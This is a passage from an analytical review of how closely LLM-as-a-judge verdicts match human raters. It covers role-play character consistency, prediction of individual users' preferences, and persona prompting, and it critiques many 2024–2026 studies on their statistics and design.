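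The filter probably also concentrated errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, a strong model will rarely give the keyed answer more than 50%, so the item stays in. In one of the paper's own examples, from *A Storm of Swords*, the key lists Tywin Lannister as the speaker, but the accompanying explanation supports his son Tyrion. The explanation must be right, because the speaker wonders whether "my father" would forgive him. Tywin also appears twice among the answer options, once as "Lord Tywin Lannister". Choosing the most similar profiles as wrong answers tends to produce such duplicates.

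If 2% of the original items had a wrong answer key and all of them passed the filter, they would make up nearly 8% of the benchmark. The volunteers scored 93% on novels, which suggests that such errors were rare among the questions they saw.

### Ron or Hermione?

Zhou and colleagues say it is trivial for people to identify the last speaker in one exchange from *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*. Harry thinks, "Why doesn't Ron understand how important this is?" and then says he wants to know what "he", meaning Draco Malfoy, is up to. Someone replies that Harry is getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy. The candidates are Hermione, Ginny, Ron and Harry. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione 75% and Ron, the right answer, 10%.

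According to the paper, a reader can identify Ron unambiguously as the speaker because Harry's thought names him and the reply addresses Harry. But the form of address rules out only Harry, who could just as naturally be thinking about Ron while complaining to Hermione. Ron is a reasonable guess, and 10% was too low, but the exchange doesn't establish that he is the speaker.

Gemini also relied on a thought attributed to the second speaker, "I need to be careful here," which makes Ron sound more like Hermione. Rowling tells nearly all of the novel from Harry's point of view, so whoever prepared the dataset probably wrote it.

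Other examples are much stronger evidence that models miss things people notice. In *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, Huckleberry Finn addresses Tom by name and suggests that they leave town. GPT-4o gave a 60% probability that the reply also came from Huckleberry, which would mean he was answering himself. In another Harry Potter scene, the speaker quotes something "Mr. Weasley" said. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an 85% probability that the speaker was Ron, although Ron would call his own father Dad.

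### Does a judge need to guess the speaker at all?

In most role-play evaluations, the transcript labels the speakers and the prompt specifies which one to rate, so the judge doesn't have to guess who is speaking. Some failures on the guessing task would still matter, because a judge that finds it natural for Ron to say "Mr. Weasley" may overlook the same mistake in an agent playing Ron. Keeping track of speakers also matters in group conversations.

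Recognisability is a poor measure of how well a character is played. A model playing Coach Ray could shout "Drop and give me twenty!" in every message, which would make him easy to identify but tiresome to talk to. A subtler performance might be harder to identify because many of its lines could have come from another gruff but kind person. To assess it, the judge would need to see how Ray responds to Ana over the whole conversation, but *PersonaEval* shows only two turns. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call their test a first step.

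*PersonaEval* does not test whether models that are better at guessing who is speaking agree more closely with people about the quality of role-play. Until someone tests this, a low score is a reason to doubt a judge's ratings, but it does not show that they are wrong.

### Comparing the scores directly

*From Facts to Insights* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest agreement with individual raters. It tests whether agents can interpret a long history as their character would. One agent has to explain why Ms. Zhang has stopped joining community activities. The history mentions in passing that she had tuberculosis and that her neighbours have been avoiding her. The intended insight is that she fears stigma, which an answer like "she might feel lonely" doesn't identify.

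GPT-5.1 and two human annotators scored replies to 200 such questions for information, logic, consistency with the character, and how engaging and natural they were. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with the two annotators' scores at 0.82 and 0.84, while the annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.88. GPT-5.1 therefore agreed with each annotator almost as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. But these figures average over all four qualities, so agreement on consistency with the character could be lower.

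GPT-5.1 and the annotators also saw a reference answer, so they were partly checking whether a reply contained the expected insight. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of writing tasks, found that a good reference improved judges' agreement with expert raters more than any other part of the prompt did. Coach Ray's conversation with Ana has no reference answer, so the correlations might not hold there.

Zhang and colleagues also report more than 99% agreement between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They compared the two judges' average scores for each system, which all lie between 3.3 and 4.4 on a five-point scale. By the same measure, a judge that gave every reply a 4 would show 92% to 95% agreement with GPT-5.1.

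Luz de Araujo and colleagues had agents play eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They scored the replies with Atla Selene Mini, an open model built for judging, and one of the researchers rated 50 of them using the same rubrics. The model's score matched the researcher's exactly 64% of the time and was within one point 94% of the time. With only 50 replies, the 95% confidence interval around 64% runs from about 50% to 76%. Only one person rated the replies, so we don't know how often two people would have given the same score.

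Agreement varied much more on the study's other tasks, for each of which the researcher rated another 50 responses:

| What the judge decided | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent refused a request | 98% | 0.96 |
| Which of two answers to a question about the character was better | 72% | 0.44 |
| Which of two answers to a general request was better | 58% | 0.12 |

The researchers attribute the last result to pairs in which the two answers were equally good or equally bad. Their overall kappa of 0.65 does not show this range.

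The judge's scores indicate that the agents gradually lost their characters, and that this happened faster when users asked for practical help than when they interviewed the character. There is also evidence for this main finding that doesn't depend on the judge. A separate program looked for word patterns that distinguished an agent playing a character from the same model without one. It found 41% fewer of these patterns by the end of the conversations, which supports the conclusion that the agents were drifting back to their default style.

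Famous characters may also be a special case. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) compared replies that agents wrote with the characters' names hidden and with them visible, and a judge preferred the ones written with the names visible. The study takes this as a sign that agents rely on what they learned about a character in training. A judge may have learned about the character too, but neither could have learned about Coach Ray, because the developer invented him.

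### Clients who know too much law

People and model judges can also disagree about what a role allows. *LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulates Chinese civil lawsuits from the first legal consultation to the appeal, with models playing the clients, lawyers and court judges. For 100 cases, 217 people with a legal background, recruited from law schools, rated how consistently each role was played. They and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the same ten-point rubric, which covered whether a character acted in line with its interests and whether it sounded different from the other roles.

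| Role | People's average | Claude's average | Scores within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 8.96 | 7.73 | 56.7% |
| Lawyer | 9.04 | 9.19 | 92.8% |
| Court judge | 8.93 | 9.48 | 81.4% |

Zuo and colleagues explain that people tolerated clients who sounded legally informed, while Claude treated such talk as breaking character. Suppose a man suing over an unpaid loan says that the bank's transfer note establishes the legal nature of the payment. A law student might accept this as sensible, but Claude might object that he sounds like a lawyer.

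Claude could be right. Law students hear legal language every day and may no longer notice when an ordinary person wouldn't use it. But the simulation assigns each client a level of legal knowledge, and those at the highest level are supposed to understand evidence and procedure. Zuo and colleagues don't report how the disagreements compare across levels, which would help show whether Claude or the students misread the role.

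The paper concludes that Claude's scores are conservative lower bounds on quality. This is true for the clients, whom Claude scored lower than people did, but Claude scored the lawyers and court judges higher than people did. A developer who used Claude's scores to decide which role needed work would pick the client, although people scored the three roles almost the same.

The percentages within one point are also less informative than they seem, because 73% of the human ratings were a 9 or a 10. A judge that always answered 9 would be within a point of at least 73% of them. Claude's scores were within a point of the human scores 64.4% of the time across all roles and stages of the lawsuit. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the study seems to have averaged several people's ratings of each case before comparing them with Claude's, but averaging would bring most human scores even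 closer to 9. Without a correlation, we can't tell whether Claude gave its lower scores to the performances that people found weaker.

### Easy comparisons and clear breaches

Human raters agree only moderately about role-play. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026), five people who knew role-play well rated 450 rewritten lines. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for whether a line sounded natural, without forced catchphrases. This gives a rough idea of how closely a model judge could be expected to agree with people, but it can't be compared directly with the study's own judge, DeepSeek V3, which scored different qualities.

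Much higher figures often come from easier tasks. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same system as the majority of three annotators in 90% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the aspect of character they were judging. Each sample was a long story that took an annotator about an hour. But one of the three pairings compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-4o, a much older model, and another compared a small model trained for the task with one that was not. As on MT-Bench, agreement is likely to be lower for closely matched systems.

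Other checks can't measure independent agreement between the judge and people. In one part of *ArcANE* (2026), annotators saw the judge's score before giving their own. The paper describes this as a measure of how much people adjust the judge's scores, and it adds a separate blind study. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to rescore some of GPT-5.5's verdicts, but the three models could share a bias.

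Judges do better when a role comes with explicit rules. In *RoleFUZZER* (2026), GPT-5-mini and human annotators checked each reply against every principle in the agent's role description, using the same definition of a clear breach. The model and the annotators agreed on 90.7% of judgments about clear breaches and 76.1% of overall judgments, about as often as people agreed with each other. If clear breaches were rare, much of the 90.7% could be agreement that there was no clear breach. Still, a developer could turn part of Coach Ray's description into explicit rules, such as that he never mentions being an AI.

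A program can detect some breaches of character without a judge. In *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models*, El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues (2025) scored single replies automatically. In one scenario, an agent plays a Russian monk in 1125, and someone asks him who directed *Inception*. GPT-4o, still addressing the questioner as "my dear brother", named Christopher Nolan. It passed 5.8% of such tests, compared with 59.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For other scenarios, volunteers voted on what the character would feel or decide, and the researchers dropped scenarios without a clear majority. They left out conversational style and personality because a single reply usually isn't enough to assess them.

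## Can a judge predict what a particular person would prefer?

A judge can check whether Coach Ray follows the rules written for his character, but it can't tell from those rules whether Ana would like him. Developers who tailor assistants to individual users often give a judge a description of the user and ask which of two replies that user would choose. Judges usually predict users' actual choices better than chance, but much of their success comes from recognising replies that most people would like. Giving a judge a few of the person's earlier choices helps more than giving it their age, country or religion, though the gains so far are small.

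### The first test of a personalised judge

In 2024, Dong and colleagues checked a judge's guesses about people's preferences against those people's own answers, and had the judge rate its certainty in each guess from 1 to 100. They tested four models on four datasets. The best was the model they call GPT-4, which is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o according to their appendix.

| Dataset | What the judge had to pick | GPT-4's accuracy |
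|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which of two answers the person wrote | 94.6% |
| PRISM | Which of two AI replies the person rated higher | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | Which of two survey answers the person gave | 63.5% |
| Empathic Conversations | Which of two reactions to a news article the person wrote | 59.1% |

Random guessing would score 50% on each dataset. Only PRISM contains preferences between AI replies. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, wrote their own messages to language models and rated the replies from 1 to 100. Dong and colleagues used only the opening messages and dropped pairs of replies that the person had rated within ten points of each other, which removed many of the hardest cases. OpinionQA comes from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They took one two-option question from each of 15 topics, with about 200 people's answers per question. The profiles were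 mostly demographic facts such as age, education and religion, but those for Empathic Conversations also included personality scores.

GPT-4 averaged 72.5% over the four datasets, but 65.1% without Personal Reddit. Personal Reddit was designed to test whether models can infer personal details from what people write, so the right answer usually reveals something in the profile. Dong and colleagues compare the task to matching someone who enjoys outdoor activities with the answer "I love hiking". Profiles help less in Empathic Conversations, because its articles are so sad that different people react in much the same way.

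### How much did the profile help?

Dong and colleagues attribute much of the error to persona sparsity, the lack of relevant facts in a profile. A judge couldn't tell from Ana's age, country and religion whether she wants sympathy after a failed exam. To test the effect of sparse profiles, they removed most of the facts and ran the judge again. The accuracies below include both its confident and less confident answers.

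| Profile given to GPT-4 | PRISM: accuracy | PRISM: certainty above the threshold | OpinionQA: accuracy | OpinionQA: certainty above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.7% | 120 pairs | 63.4% | 480 answers |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 70.6% | 115 pairs | 61.2% | 239 answers |
| Religion only | 72.7% | 92 pairs | 58.8% | 10 answers |

On PRISM, GPT-4 did as well with only a person's religion as with the whole profile. With about 990 pairs, chance could hide a difference of two or three points, but the other facts in the profile clearly didn't help much. Dong and colleagues explain that one reply was often so much better than the other that the profile hardly mattered. A judge can therefore score over 70% on PRISM mainly by choosing the better reply, so its accuracy there is weak evidence that it understands individual users.

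Removing facts had more effect on OpinionQA, where accuracy fell by four to five points. The drop might have been larger if GPT-4's accuracy had not already been so close to chance. The ablation is also little help in identifying which facts matter, because Dong and colleagues left political party and ideology out of the set they called important, though the full OpinionQA profile includes both. On a survey full of political questions, those two facts alone might have been more useful than the three they kept.

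The paper also reports accuracy without a profile: 68.5% on PRISM, 57.5% on OpinionQA and 49.8% on Empathic Conversations. It isn't clear which model these figures describe, because the table's caption names Cohere's Command R+ but the scores beside them are GPT-4's. If the no-profile figures are GPT-4's, the profile added 4.3, 6.0 and 9.3 percentage points. If they are Command R+'s, it added 3.5, 4.1 and 4.3. Either way, the profile produced a net gain of fewer than one correct verdict in every ten cases.

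### Answering only when certain

If some profiles contain too little information to predict a person's preference, one remedy is to ignore the judge's answers in those cases. Dong and colleagues kept only answers for which the model's certainty was at least 80 out of 100. They had also tried letting the judge declare a tie, but models rarely did. A numerical threshold also lets the developer choose how many cases to keep.

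| Dataset | Answers GPT-4 was certain about | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 243 of 523 | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| PRISM | 120 of 991 | 90.0% | 70.3% |
| OpinionQA | 480 of 3,015 | 80.2% | 60.2% |
| Empathic Conversations | 4 of 506 | 4 out of 4 | 58.8% |

A higher threshold reduces errors but keeps fewer pairs. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right on 108 of the 120 pairs kept, but a developer who wanted that accuracy would have to ask real users about the other 871. On Empathic Conversations, the threshold leaves almost no pairs to score, which is appropriate because GPT-4 was mostly guessing on that task.

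High certainty doesn't show that the profile was informative. When GPT-4 was given only a person's religion, it still reported high certainty on 92 PRISM pairs and got 81 of them right. One reply was probably plainly better in those pairs. On OpinionQA, by contrast, its certainty nearly disappeared when the profile was removed, as it should have. A developer comparing two ways of personalising an assistant needs certainty that depends on the profile, because cases that anyone could decide without one don't test personalisation.

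The same threshold also works differently for different models. On OpinionQA, 2,890 of GPT-3.5's 2,992 answers counted as certain, but only 56.8% of those were correct, a slightly lower share than among the rest. Only two of Command R+'s 3,015 answers counted as certain. A developer would need some real users' choices to find a threshold that works for a particular judge.

### Outsiders with the same profile

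On OpinionQA, the majority vote of three crowdworkers was about as accurate as GPT-4, and individual crowdworkers did slightly worse, at 59.6%. Dong and colleagues also report that GPT-4 beat people on the questions where each was most certain. But GPT-4 answered 38 of its 48 questions correctly and the crowdworkers 30 of their 42, a difference that could easily be chance (p is about 0.4).

The crowdworkers also disagreed with one another. Two who read the same profile gave the same answer 59.7% of the time, which Dong and colleagues call reasonably high. If the two possible answers were equally common, that would be a kappa of only about 0.19. Outsiders' judgments are a poor replacement for the person's own when the outsiders can't predict that person's answers or agree with one another.

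*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) reports a much higher figure, but it comes from asking outsiders a different question. The researchers wrote short user profiles from people's posts on the social network Bluesky and used them to train models to personalise their answers. They tested the models on URS Bench, a collection of real requests for advice, creative help and leisure ideas. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, saw a profile with each answer. Nine computer science graduate students checked the judge by reading the same profiles and choosing the more personalised and useful of two answers. The judge matched their majority choice 90.14% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80.

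None of the students was the person described in the profile, so the study had no first-person choice to compare with the judge's. The profiles came from Bluesky and the requests from a separate dataset, so that person had probably never asked the question either. The study shows that a judge and a student can agree about which answer fits a description. This is easier than predicting a real person's choice, because both can look for mentions of the interests listed in the profile. The comparisons also included models before and after training, and some of those pairs may have been very unequal.

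An answer that fits the profile can still annoy the user. Li and colleagues report that their trained models sometimes brought profile details into answers to unrelated questions. One model answered a query about hazardous incidents by drawing on the user's interest in *Barbie* and *Tamako Market*, a Japanese cartoon. An outside judge looking for signs of personalisation might give credit for that, even though the user who asked about the hazard would not. A second judge, Qwen3-235B, ranked the models almost exactly as the first had (rank correlation 0.945), but it was given the same profiles and had no better information about what users wanted.

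### What a person chose before

A person's earlier choices are a more direct guide to what they would prefer than demographic facts. If Ana has picked a blunt reply over a gentle one in four conversations, a judge has some reason to expect she will like Coach Ray. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict a person's ratings of hate speech, toxicity, moral questions and survey opinions. They compared predictions from demographics, from the person's earlier ratings, and from a "value profile", a description of the person's values that another model had inferred from those ratings.

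On the four datasets large enough for firm conclusions, earlier ratings predicted new ones best, and the written value profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings. Demographics generally added little, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation was highly predictive. That exception supports the suspicion that Dong and colleagues removed the most useful facts in their ablation. It also shows that whether a profile is too sparse depends on the question as much as on the profile's length, since someone's party predicts their view of taxes much better than how they like to be comforted.

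In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), judges that read a profile distilled from a person's listening history matched or outperformed judges that read the history itself. A listening log shows what someone played but not why, so interpreting it may help more than interpreting explicit ratings.

Two studies have tested whether earlier choices help a judge of AI replies. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used choices made by 131 visitors to Chatbot Arena and 723 PRISM participants. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, questions that a model classified as ones that could have different answers for different people, and pairs on which five judges strongly disagreed. The last filter removes most pairs in which one reply is obviously better, which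 addresses the main weakness of the 2024 test. It also lowers the judges' scores, so they don't show how accurate the judges would be on ordinary pairs.

One method has the judge guess which of two replies a user chose and explain the guess. It discards explanations that led to wrong guesses, writes a description of the user from the rest, and then looks for the past choices that best help the judge predict the user's other choices. With Llama 3.3 70B, including the past choices improved predictions, but the written description alone didn't help.

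*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected richer records from fewer people. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of AI replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and answered A, B or neutral. Each annotator then watched a replay of the session and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers put up to eight of a person's judgments in the judge's prompt and tested the judge on 60 other judgments by the same person.

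| Test | Random guessing | Judge with no personal information | Judge with demographics | Judge with the person's past choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM | 50% | 54.4% | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| Ryan and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 50% | 56.7% | not available | 62.0% |
| He and colleagues, harmlessness | 33% | 48.2% | not tested | 58.1% |
| He and colleagues, helpfulness | 33% | 50.0% | not tested | 55.8% |

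The demographic judge in the first row used Dong and colleagues' own prompt and did no better than a judge given no information about the person. Past choices improved accuracy by 3 to 10 points in all four tests. The figures from He and colleagues are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet given eight past judgments and the spoken reasons for them. They recommend this setup after trying 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of record, so some of its advantage may be due to chance. The average gain across all 64 was 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness.

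### Learning the person or learning the crowd?

Examples might help a judge by showing what this person likes, or by showing how people in general tend to answer such questions. He et al. separated the two effects by giving the judge another annotator's examples instead. Accuracy was 2.8 points lower for harmlessness and 4.4 points lower for helpfulness, so part of the benefit came from the examples being the person's own.

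On average, the judge did not do significantly better than a rule that always predicts the answer a given annotator uses most. It scored 1.9 points lower than the rule for harmlessness and 4.2 points higher for helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. He and colleagues also looked at cases in which a person disagreed with the majority of annotators. The judge predicted the person's answer in 37% of these cases for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness. They point out that predicting the majority's answer would never succeed in these cases. However, guessing at random among three answers would succeed 33% of the time.

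Accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 39% to 66% on helpfulness, and it was lowest for people who often answered "neutral" or often disagreed with the majority. Personalisation matters most for people with unusual tastes, because an ordinary judge already serves other people well. If judges are also least certain about these users, a certainty threshold will tend to exclude them.

Adding spoken reasons to an annotator's past judgments raised average accuracy by 1.6 points for harmlessness and 3.6 for helpfulness, but adding a log of what the annotator clicked on and for how long lowered it. The reasons took about five times as long to collect as the logs.

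In Ryan and colleagues' tests, a judge trained on many users' choices predicted individual preferences much more accurately than a judge given each user's history. The trained judge, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, had no information about who had made which choice. It predicted 63.5% of the PRISM choices and 71.5% of the Chatbot Arena choices. Even a 3B model trained this way reached 61.7% on PRISM. Adding personal descriptions to the trained 70B model changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point on either dataset, within the margin of error.

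The inferred descriptions of users were also not very specific to each person. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI system. A separate model judged that Llama 70B's description of a participant strongly matched that person's own statement 56.1% of the time, but the description also matched a randomly chosen participant's statement about 47% of the time. Most of the descriptions' content would have suited many people. For example, one of the most common types Ryan and colleagues found among the Chatbot Arena descriptions was a person who appreciates analytical depth.

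A longer history of a person's choices might improve these predictions. On Chatbot Arena, each extra past choice raised accuracy by almost 0.8 points, and five were enough to beat a judge with no history. But the test stopped at 15 choices, and the gains can't continue at that rate for long. History may also help newer models less. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 68.1% of the Chatbot Arena choices with no personal information and 66.4% with it, though Google may have trained the model on this public dataset. Ryan and colleagues say that academic researchers have no real dataset in which the same people return for hundreds of conversations. Companies with large chat services have such records and could test long histories, but outsiders can't.

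### Going back to the same people

People aren't perfectly consistent, so even an ideal judge would sometimes fail to predict their preferences. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful estimate of this limit. It brought back 530 participants from the original PRISM study two years later. Each participant talked with four models side by side, on up to four subjects, then rated and ranked the conversations. The model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

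GPT-4o then used the transcripts of each person's four conversations and a profile of the person to predict how they would rank the conversations. The profile was fuller than in most earlier tests, because it included the person's own account of their values and of how an AI system should behave, as well as demographics. GPT-4o identified the favourite in 40.1% of 1,855 cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. That is about a third of the way from guessing to people's consistency with themselves. All the simulations used the profile, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the improvement over chance.

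The order of the transcripts affected GPT-4o more than it affected people. It ranked the first conversation best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for the participants. Running each case in several orders would probably have improved how accurately it predicted individuals' preferences.

Because Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, these errors mostly cancelled out in the averages. Estimates of the four models' popularity from GPT-4o and from the participants correlated at 0.99. However, a high correlation is easy to get with only four models, and GPT-4o reversed the top two. One was fine-tuned on each participant's own earlier ratings, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on everybody's ratings together. People slightly preferred the first, by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the difference was not statistically significant in the rankings.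 The reversal still matters because only this comparison isolated the value of adapting to the individual. In a separate test of simulated users, GPT-4o held the conversations itself before ranking them, and the results were weaker.

A fuller record of a user doesn't guarantee a good prediction of what they want when they care about details. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied a research assistant that infers a profile from papers the user chooses, suggests ways to tailor a report, and writes the report. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer science researchers tried it on their own questions and said what they liked and disliked. They were satisfied with 73% of what they saw.

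Four judges then tried to predict these reactions. They had the same papers, suggestions and reports as the users, a definition of each possible fault, and six worked examples. For each item a user had disliked, the researchers included two that the same user had liked, so a judge that always predicted satisfaction would be right two thirds of the time. No judge did significantly better than that on profiles, suggestions or reports. With only about 280 complaints, of many kinds, the test might have missed a judge with modest skill, but it should have detected one good enough to replace the users.

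Some of the complaints show why context didn't help. Users objected when the profile presented a habit from one or two papers as a general trait, or when a suggestion was so narrow that it would have left out things they wanted to read. They also rejected accurate but unimportant statements about themselves. A judge can tell from a researcher's papers whether she has worked on question answering, but not whether she wants this report to be about it.

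Balepur and colleagues also surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Seventeen used language models as judges, and ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable. Only two of the 31 ran a study with real end users.

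## Does giving the judge a persona bring its verdicts closer to people's?

Even if a judge can't predict whether Ana will like Coach Ray, a developer may want to know how young women in general would rate him, or how student counsellors would. The usual method is to give the judge a persona, such as "You are a 22-year-old woman with a college degree", and have it score the conversation again. Personas change judges' verdicts, but often only by making the judge stricter or more lenient, or by pushing it towards a stereotype. Panels of personas have done better, at least at predicting people's average rating.

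Suppose a judge gives one of Coach Ray's replies a 4 with no persona, a 3 as a young woman and a 2 as a counsellor. The personas changed the rating, but the developer needs ratings from real young women and counsellors to know whether the changes made it more accurate. If young women gave the reply 4.2 on average, the young-woman persona made the judge's rating less accurate.

### How much of a rating depends on the rater

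In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much of the variation in people's ratings a persona could explain at best. They took ten datasets in which people had rated text for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony, and used regression to predict the ratings from facts about the raters. Those facts explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The highest figure came from a toxicity dataset that recorded raters' attitudes and habits as well as their demographics. By comparison, facts of this kind explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

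For politeness, the raters' characteristics explained 1.4% of the variance, differences between the emails explained 44%, and more than half remained unexplained. Even explaining 3% of the variance reduces the typical prediction error by only about 1.5%, so a judge that used the raters' characteristics perfectly would predict ratings only slightly better.

Groups can still differ on average. If Black raters found comments a fifth of a point more offensive than other raters did, knowing a rater's race would do little to predict a single rating, because people within each group vary so much. But a developer who wanted Black raters' average rating would need to know about the difference.

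Hu and Collier then had six models predict individual ratings with and without the rater's persona, using 600 ratings from each of four datasets.

| Task | GPT-4's kappa, no persona | GPT-4's kappa, with persona | Average change over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of tweets | 0.42 | 0.40 | +0.02 |
| Toxicity of online comments | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Irony | 0.12 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| Politeness of emails | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

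Personas reduced the size of the models' errors more than they improved kappa. For online comments, the average gap between the models' ratings and people's shrank by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, but kappa didn't rise. A persona can do this by moving all of a model's ratings closer to the usual human level, without helping the model distinguish one rater from another.

Models could use a persona when it contained relevant facts. On 21 election survey questions, the best model captured about 81% of the variance that a regression trained on real answers could explain. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, as it did for most of the text-rating datasets, the models often captured almost none.

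### Moving toward a group or toward a stereotype

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether personas help newer models reproduce the ratings of whole groups. It used 43,402 ratings from 971 people, who had scored the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of workplace emails and the intimacy of tweets. Twenty-three open models scored the same texts with no persona, and then with one or two facts about a rater's gender, age, race or education.

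The researchers compared the full spread of ratings because averages can hide disagreement. On a scale where 5 is the most offensive, four men rated one comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the women were far more divided. When given a woman's persona, Llama 70B assigned 84% probability to a rating of 1 and almost none to 3 or 5.

Without a persona, most models came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people. For instruction-tuned models, the kind developers normally use as judges, adding a persona made almost no difference to average agreement with people's ratings. But agreement rose for White people and men, and fell for Black people, Asian people and women.

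Personas reduced judges' agreement with people most on offensiveness. Giving a judge a Black rater's persona moved its ratings further from those of Black raters, equivalent to shifting 30% of its probability one step along the scale. Larger models did not respond better to personas. Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, improved slightly for every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning introduces the problem.

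They also measured how much each group's offensiveness ratings differed from the overall human average, and compared that with how much the persona changed the instruction-tuned judges' ratings. The table gives both in points on the five-point scale.

| Group | Real difference from all raters | Change caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
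| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, but giving the judges a woman's persona made them rate comments as more offensive. The Black persona shifted the judges' ratings in the right direction, but about 50% too far.

A persona that shifts a judge's ratings in the right direction can still increase its error if the judge was already too severe. For example, if a group rates a comment 2.2 and the judge gives it 2.6 with no persona, a persona that adds 0.3 points increases the error from 0.4 to 0.7. On offensiveness, the more a persona raised a judge's ratings, the further those ratings moved from the group's (correlation −0.93).

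For politeness, by contrast, personas brought the judges' scores closer to people's. The judges started about 0.8 points below people, and personas tended to raise their scores. But only 5 of 11 personas moved scores in the direction that the group described by the persona actually differed from other raters. Telling the judges to score more generously might have worked just as well.

Adding more facts about the rater doesn't reliably help. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available facts with five models and five tasks. On toxicity, Mistral-7B's kappa with individual raters rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt included the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Using all eight facts was never the best choice. On politeness, adding the rater's race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

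The best results probably exaggerate the benefit of a persona. Eight persona facts can form 255 combinations, and the highest of 255 scores will often beat a single baseline by luck. To avoid this, a developer would have to choose a combination using one set of ratings and test it on another.

### Caricature and flattening

Caricature exaggerates the differences between groups, while flattening removes the differences among people within a group. A judge can do both, for example by predicting that all women will object to Coach Ray and all men will approve of him.

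Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found severe caricature in simulated survey answers. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographics of real respondents to two large surveys. On a question about confidence in banks, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers but up to 67% of the variation in a model's. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

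Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a simple table that gave the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American social attitudes, the models at best matched the table. On values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the strongest simple method. Survey attitudes aren't ratings of conversations, but giving a judge a persona raises the same problem of how much a person's group should affect the answer.

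*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared free associations from people and models. Simulated members of a group gave more similar answers than real members did, even when the model was simulating individuals. Longer personas may not solve this. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya and Singla (2026) found that more detailed descriptions made different personas behave more alike and failed to preserve disagreement between human subgroups.

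Personas that each seem convincing can still form an unrealistic population. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites a finding that the models most faithful to individual personas produced the most polarised populations. It also cites a review of 63 persona studies, only 35% of which reported anything about whether their personas were representative.

### Asking what a group thinks

A developer can ask a model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, instead of telling it to answer as a woman. Amin, Tian and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026). At least 50 members of each gender group had said whether they found each comment toxic, and GPT models estimated each group's percentage without seeing those answers. For women, a single estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

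This is an advantage when a developer can afford only a few raters, but an estimate from a handful of yes-or-no answers is easy to beat. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, the percentage among four random members will typically be off by about 24 points. As the sample of people grew, its estimate would soon become more accurate than the model's.

The models made better estimates for these broad groups than human insiders and outsiders did. On a separate dataset of conversations, one model's errors grew as the groups became narrower, and were generally larger for less common racial groups. People were better than most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Switching on a model's reasoning mode could make its estimates worse, because the model then applied a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how the group would respond.

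### What an expert persona changed

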